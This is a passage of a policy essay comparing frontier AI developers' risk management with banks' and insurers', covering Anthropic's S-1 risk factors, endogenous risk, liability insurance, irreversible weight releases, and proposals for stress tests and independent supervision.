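A government can also act without a consultation period. In June 2026 Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against an export control, according to Fortune (2026). A register of pending rules would not list such an order in advance. One analyst told Fortune that investors in AI companies should have expected the government to intervene. That may be true, but a compliance manager could not have used that expectation to predict the date.

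### What Anthropic tells investors

American companies that go public must describe the main risks to their business. Anthropic did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. According to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026), the company warns that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. The US government might also restrict Anthropic's dealings with customers linked to China, require new technical controls on access, or limit where the company can deploy its models. The Chinese government might respond by limiting access to American models.

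The competitive risks include Anthropic's own research plans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems can help build their successors faster. He concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down this danger.

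Companies' lists of risks are a weak indicator. Lawyers write them broadly to protect the company from lawsuits, and the lists don't rank the risks by probability. But publicly traded companies have to update them, so in a year an outsider could compare the two versions and see which warnings Anthropic had added or removed.

### One colour, opposite meanings

The filing describes strict regulation as a danger to the business, while Amodei, as chief executive, is asking for laws to slow AI development. These positions are compatible because a rule can raise a developer's costs and lower the risk to everyone else. A single traffic-light rating for regulatory change would be useless because it could not show both effects.

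| Change | Costs and legal risk for a closed developer | Risk to the public |
|---|---|---|
| EU delays its high-risk duties | Lower for now | Higher until the duties apply |
| New York cuts its penalties | Lower | Higher, if smaller fines deter less |
| Congress requires independent audits | Higher | Lower, if the auditors are good |
| Washington bans Chinese open-weight models for US companies | Lower, with fewer competitors | Little changed |

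The entry on bans follows an argument Amodei made in a post Anthropic published in July. He thinks criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so banning those businesses would not stop the criminals.

A developer needs two separate indicators for regulatory change, one for its own costs and one for danger, with different people in charge of each. The delay in Europe and the smaller fines in New York look good on the first and bad on the second. Averaging the two would hide such changes. Independent audits, for example, might score plus two for cost and minus two for danger and come out as no change. The finance and legal staff would watch costs, slack and possible fines. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a single breach lasting 30 days could cost up to $30 million, against $1 million for a first violation in New York. The safety staff would watch for duties that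 governments delay or weaken, and decide each time whether the company should keep the safeguard anyway.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects, which gives it a particular reason to keep both readings.

### Who estimates the odds

Companies also lobby on the rules they track. The PRA added a three-year average to its leverage threshold after feedback about firms' ability to grow, and American banks sued over their stress tests. In July, Nvidia's and Microsoft's chief executives signed a letter against curbs on open models, which OpenAI also backed, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Anthropic instead asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently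 capable models. The first two would also hold back its Chinese competitors. When the push to override state AI laws revived in late 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who opposed it, hinted that stronger industry lobbying was behind the revival, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

A company's policy team usually knows the most about a pending rule, but the team may also be trying to stop it, and people tend to overestimate their chances of winning. The register should therefore list the company's position on each rule, and someone outside the policy team should estimate how likely the rule is to take effect on time.

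## Where does the comparison with banks and insurers fail?

An AI developer could copy a bank's register of pending rules almost unchanged. Other banking practices depend on things that AI developers lack, such as a long record of losses or a supervisor who can demand more capital. Developers cannot rely on financial reserves to cover a catastrophe, because no amount of money could pay for one, and they cannot set a safety buffer by formula, because nobody has the data. The other differences mostly change how a developer should design its indicators and responses.

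### Tightening and loosening

A widening credit-to-GDP gap is a reason for banks to hold more capital, but several AI developers' frameworks allow a developer to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an unsafe model. If developers used external indicators this way, measuring a rival's carelessness more precisely could do harm by making weaker safeguards easier to justify.

But financial regulators loosen their rules too. They released buffers in 2020, and *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) describes an earlier case. British life insurers had to show that they would stay solvent if share prices fell another 25 percent. Regulators suspended this test for several weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and weakened it when shares fell again in 2002. They feared that insurers would all sell shares to pass, pushing prices down and putting more insurers in danger. A precaution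 that made sense for one insurer could do damage if all of them took it. AI developers argue nearly the opposite about pauses, which they say work only if everyone joins.

The case for releasing a capital buffer doesn't carry over to safeguards, though. Capital is meant to be used up in covering losses, but an attack doesn't use up a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, and switching the filter off frees no resources to cover losses.

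Banks also loosen their standards to match rivals. In the Federal Reserve's quarterly survey of loan officers, banks that ease lending standards have often cited competition from other lenders. In July 2007 Charles Prince, then Citigroup's chief executive, said of the boom in buyout loans that as long as the music was playing, "you've got to get up and dance". Danielsson and Shin describe a similar spiral around Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. Imitators crowded into its trades and profit margins shrank. Traders then borrowed more to make up the difference, which shrank the margins further.

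The contrast is mainly between public rules and private policies. Banks tend to loosen their lending standards when their rivals do, but their capital requirements don't fall in the same way because a regulator sets them. AI safety frameworks are closer to lending standards. A developer can partly correct for this by deciding in advance that bad news from outside may only tighten its safeguards, and by requiring someone with no stake in the product to approve any loosening. Each of Anthropic's three competitor scenarios already calls for more care.

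Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes an industry-wide ratchet, under which federal standards could never fall below a level already set. If the standards failed to keep up with a threat, the government could intervene under an emergency power, subject to prompt court review. But a ratchet also locks in mistakes. British regulators in 2001, for example, would have been worse off without the option to suspend their test.

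### When the firm moves the indicator

One bank's decisions have almost no effect on unemployment, but a leading AI developer's decisions affect how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Danielsson and Shin call this endogenous risk, meaning risk from shocks that people inside a system create, or amplify by reacting to them. A storm is an exogenous risk because forecasting it doesn't change the weather.

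Their main example is London's Millennium Bridge, which opened on June 10, 2000 and swayed so violently that it had to close for over 18 months. Each walker pushes slightly sideways with every step, and the engineers had no reason to expect thousands of strangers to push in the same direction at once. But when the bridge moved, everyone shifted their stance at the same moment to keep their balance, which moved it further. In later tests, the sway grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then became much worse when ten more joined them.

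Danielsson and Shin think traders' responses to risk can make markets riskier. Traders who approach their loss limits sell, the price drops, and more traders approach their limits. Before the stock market crash of 1987, funds worth around $100 billion, about 3 percent of the market, followed formal rules to sell as prices fell. Prices dropped about 10 percent between October 14 and 16. The rules required about $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold only about $4 billion, so roughly $8 billion of sales remained when trading opened on Monday, October 19. Danielsson and Shin compare ordinary risk models to roulette, where a player can study the wheel because the bets don't affect the ball, but they think markets are more like poker, because the other players respond.

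AI has similar feedback loops. Each new closed model helps open-weight developers catch up, partly through distillation. A closed developer can also change the measured lag by choosing when to release a model, because AISI and others count from closed models' release dates.

Suppose a closed developer finishes a model in January and could sell it at once. An open-weight lab, working independently, will match it in July, so the lag would be six months. Under the traffic-light rule for the lag, the developer gives defenders a three-month head start and begins general sales in April. The open-weight model still arrives in July, so the lag is now three months. The rule then calls for a four-month head start next time, although nothing outside the company has changed. Defenders gain nothing either, since they would have had the model for six months before the open-weight release in both cases.

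Now suppose the open-weight lab depends on copying the closed model's answers and can't start until general sales begin. Its model then arrives in October, and the head start gives defenders nine months instead of six. The value of holding a model back therefore depends on whether open-weight developers follow the leader or progress independently, and a developer can't tell which from the lag alone. It could avoid the false reading by measuring the lag from the day defenders got the model. *Endogenous and systemic risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) describes the general problem, in which people act on the risk they perceive and their actions create the actual risk. Before adopting any rule, a developer should work out how following it would change the next reading.

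The lag is still worth measuring. Danielsson and Shin note that a trader who is small relative to the market causes little feedback. A small AI company can likewise treat the lag much as a bank treats unemployment, as an outside condition that its own actions barely change. Banks as a group create much of the debt that the credit-to-GDP gap measures, but the gap is still useful because a regulator acts on all the banks at once. For the few companies at the frontier, endogenous risk is a good reason to have an outside body measure the lag and look at how the companies' responses combine.

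### Who pays for the loss

When a bank's loans go bad, its owners lose money first, but most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who had never dealt with the developer. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI help with new biological or chemical weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of Covid-19. No company could hold enough in reserve to cover that damage, and compensation couldn't undo the deaths.

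Banks harm outsiders too. Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the deposit insurance fund billions of dollars, and millions of people who had no part in the mortgage boom lost their jobs after 2008. Judge explains in a summary for Microsoft's project on AI testing (*Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*) that the 2009 stress test could be rigorous because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to support any bank that failed the test and couldn't raise enough money from investors. Bank capital is therefore only the first layer of protection, with public money behind it. Public money can repair a bank because the damage is financial, but it couldn't repair the damage from a pandemic in the same way.

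Capital-like requirements make more sense for smaller harms, which have already happened. In late July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). A developer could carry insurance against claims from such breaches, as operators of American nuclear reactors must for accidents. Those operators also contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and the insurance and the pool together would pay out about $16 billion.

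The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed something similar for AI in 2024. He wants compulsory liability insurance, along with punitive damages when a small accident could have become a catastrophe. Suppose an incident causes $10 million of damage, and a court decides that it had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The developer would pay the $10 million plus up to $1 billion for the risk it took. This would give developers a financial reason to prevent disasters too large for them to pay for. However, somebody would have to estimate the probability of disaster with very little evidence.

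For catastrophic risks, an AI developer can't copy the capital buffer. Its safety margin has to come from preventing the loss, for example by using stronger safeguards than it needs or giving defenders time to prepare.

### What can't be undone

Banks rebuild their capital after a recession, as unemployment falls and borrowers start paying again, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, its means of controlling the model are, in AISI's words, "lost permanently". The developer therefore can't plan to react to a bad indicator reading after the release, so for that model the indicator is useful only beforehand.

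Finance also has some irreversible decisions. American output never returned to its pre-2008 path, and a liability insurer can't withdraw a policy from the 1950s when an asbestos claim arrives. Releasing model weights is probably closer to selling liability insurance than to banking, because an insurer has to write its protections into the policy before selling it. The danger from released weights can also shrink. A hacking model becomes less useful as defenders fix the flaws it can find, but there is no quick way to make a whole population immune to a new disease.

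Irreversibility is a reason to set thresholds low and accept more false alarms. The two thresholds that economists tested for the credit-to-GDP gap illustrate the trade-off. The lower one caught 89 percent of crises instead of 67, but gave false alarms in 38 percent of calm quarters instead of 11. Over 20 years with one crisis and 17 calm years, the lower threshold would catch an extra 0.22 crises on average and cause about 4.6 extra years of needless caution. It is worth using if a missed crisis costs more than about 21 years of needless caution:

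$$\frac{(0.38-0.11)\times 17}{0.89-0.67} \approx 21$$

A bank regulator might doubt that it does, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model that could help someone build a biological weapon should probably accept a much worse ratio.

### Four years of evidence

Economists could test the credit-to-GDP gap on dozens of banking crises, some of them from before 1980. AI developers have about four years of experience since ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and no catastrophe to study. Four quiet years prove very little. If a catastrophe has the same probability $p$ every year, the chance of $n$ years without one is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that would still leave at least a 5 percent chance of such a quiet period is

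$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For four years, $p$ is 53 percent. It would take about 600 quiet years to support, with the same confidence, the one-in-200-year standard that European insurers use. Even this calculation is too favorable to AI, because it assumes that the risk stays constant while the models keep improving.

Tests of models' abilities give developers much more data, but the tests keep changing. Anthropic's policy once included a sixfold margin in "effective compute", similar to a bank's buffer. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. The margin was meant to ensure that warning tests went off well before a model became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. It also stopped naming its tests in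 advance, partly because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier AI risks. Most AI risk standards date from before general-purpose models, and some newer safety practices don't fit established risk management or may undermine it.

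Banks and insurers often lack data too, as the Basel Committee found when it tried to model rare operational losses. Lloyd's of London responds by capping each syndicate's loss in a described disaster without asking how likely the disaster is. An AI developer could use such caps today, but not a formula fitted to past crises. Four more years of testing alone won't change that. AISI can run a model through the same simulated attack ten times, which quickly produces evidence about what the model can do, but not about how often people use models to cause disasters.

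### Who sets the scenario

No authority tests AI developers as the Federal Reserve tests the large banks, with a common scenario and its own models.

In the United States, developers choose whether to take part in testing. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an executive order of June 2, 2026 encourages them to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models but expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to CAISI, the government's testing center.

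In August the White House finalised voluntary tests of AI models' hacking ability, but an official gave Rozen no details of the measures or how the government would report the results. CBS News (2026) later reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework. A bank that knew only this much about its stress test could hardly plan for it. In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

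Britain's AISI comes closest to running a common scenario. It gives each model the same simulated network attack, with the same limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. But this test measures what a model can do, while a bank stress test measures how well the bank would hold up. AISI also has no power to make a developer change anything.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can check a developer's findings, but the developer still decides most of what is assessed, because it chooses the scenarios in its own risk report. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would stop only the official downloads.

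### Proposals for supervision

British calls for "AI stress tests" mostly concern banks. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that such tests could be "extremely valuable", according to the trade publication QA Financial. The MPs worried that many financial firms might rely on similar AI models and worsen a crisis by reacting in the same way, a problem Danielsson and Shin described in 1987.

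Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI developers, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American brokerage firms. Independent experts would review models, and government agencies would help design the tests (Claims Journal, 2026). The Trump administration circulated a draft order for a similar body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that work on the order stopped.

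Other proposals would give the government more power. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic asked Congress in June to require tests and an independent evaluator, and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. The rules would apply to the largest models from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Under the FRONTIER Act, now in committee, independent verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). That standard is much vaguer than a minimum capital ratio of 4.5 percent, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

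OpenAI published its own blueprint, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the blueprint was far more specific about overriding state laws than about measurement methods, thresholds or who would carry out the assessments, all of which a stress test needs.

Two proposals borrow more from financial supervision. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI, as the United States does with banks and insurers, rather than individual models. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* argues for supervisors with discretion, who could start with informal advice, then require changes or delay a launch. A stress test would suit both proposals, since it examines a whole company and interpreting the result takes judgement.

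The steps of the Federal Reserve's test would work for an AI developer too. Suppose 100 hostile campaigns reach a developer each month and its safeguards stop 95 percent of them, so 15 succeed in a quarter. In the supervisor's scenario, the number of campaigns doubles for a quarter, and a public jailbreak cuts the share stopped to 70 percent for one month. The successes are then

$$2 \times 200 \times 0.05 + 1 \times 200 \times 0.30 = 80$$

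If the supervisor tolerated at most 40, the developer would have to be able to close the jailbreak within about six days instead of a month. That requirement would work like a capital buffer, because the company would have to prepare for a bad outside scenario in advance.

The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends using several scenarios and having banks and supervisors build separate models. If supervisors had made their own estimate of how Silicon Valley Bank's depositors would behave, the bank might soon have had to drop its assumption about them. A supervisor's separate model would matter even more for AI, where nobody knows which assumptions are right.

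Judge's account of 2009 also suggests that regulators hesitate to publish bad results unless they can contain the consequences, so an AI supervisor would need the power to delay a release, and perhaps money to help defenders, before it could run an honest test.

Supervisors can fail. The Federal Reserve knew about Silicon Valley Bank's breaches but acted too late, and the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac let its equations go out of date. The supervisor doesn't have to be a government, since Lloyd's sets common scenarios for its own market. An industry-funded body could do the same for AI developers, but the companies would be paying their own examiner. Before 2008, credit rating agencies likewise took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and many of those securities got top ratings and then failed.

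Anthropic's policy addresses that conflict for reviewers of its risk reports. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. But the policy guarantees such a review only when the company's trustees ask for one, or when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that outside researchers would need.
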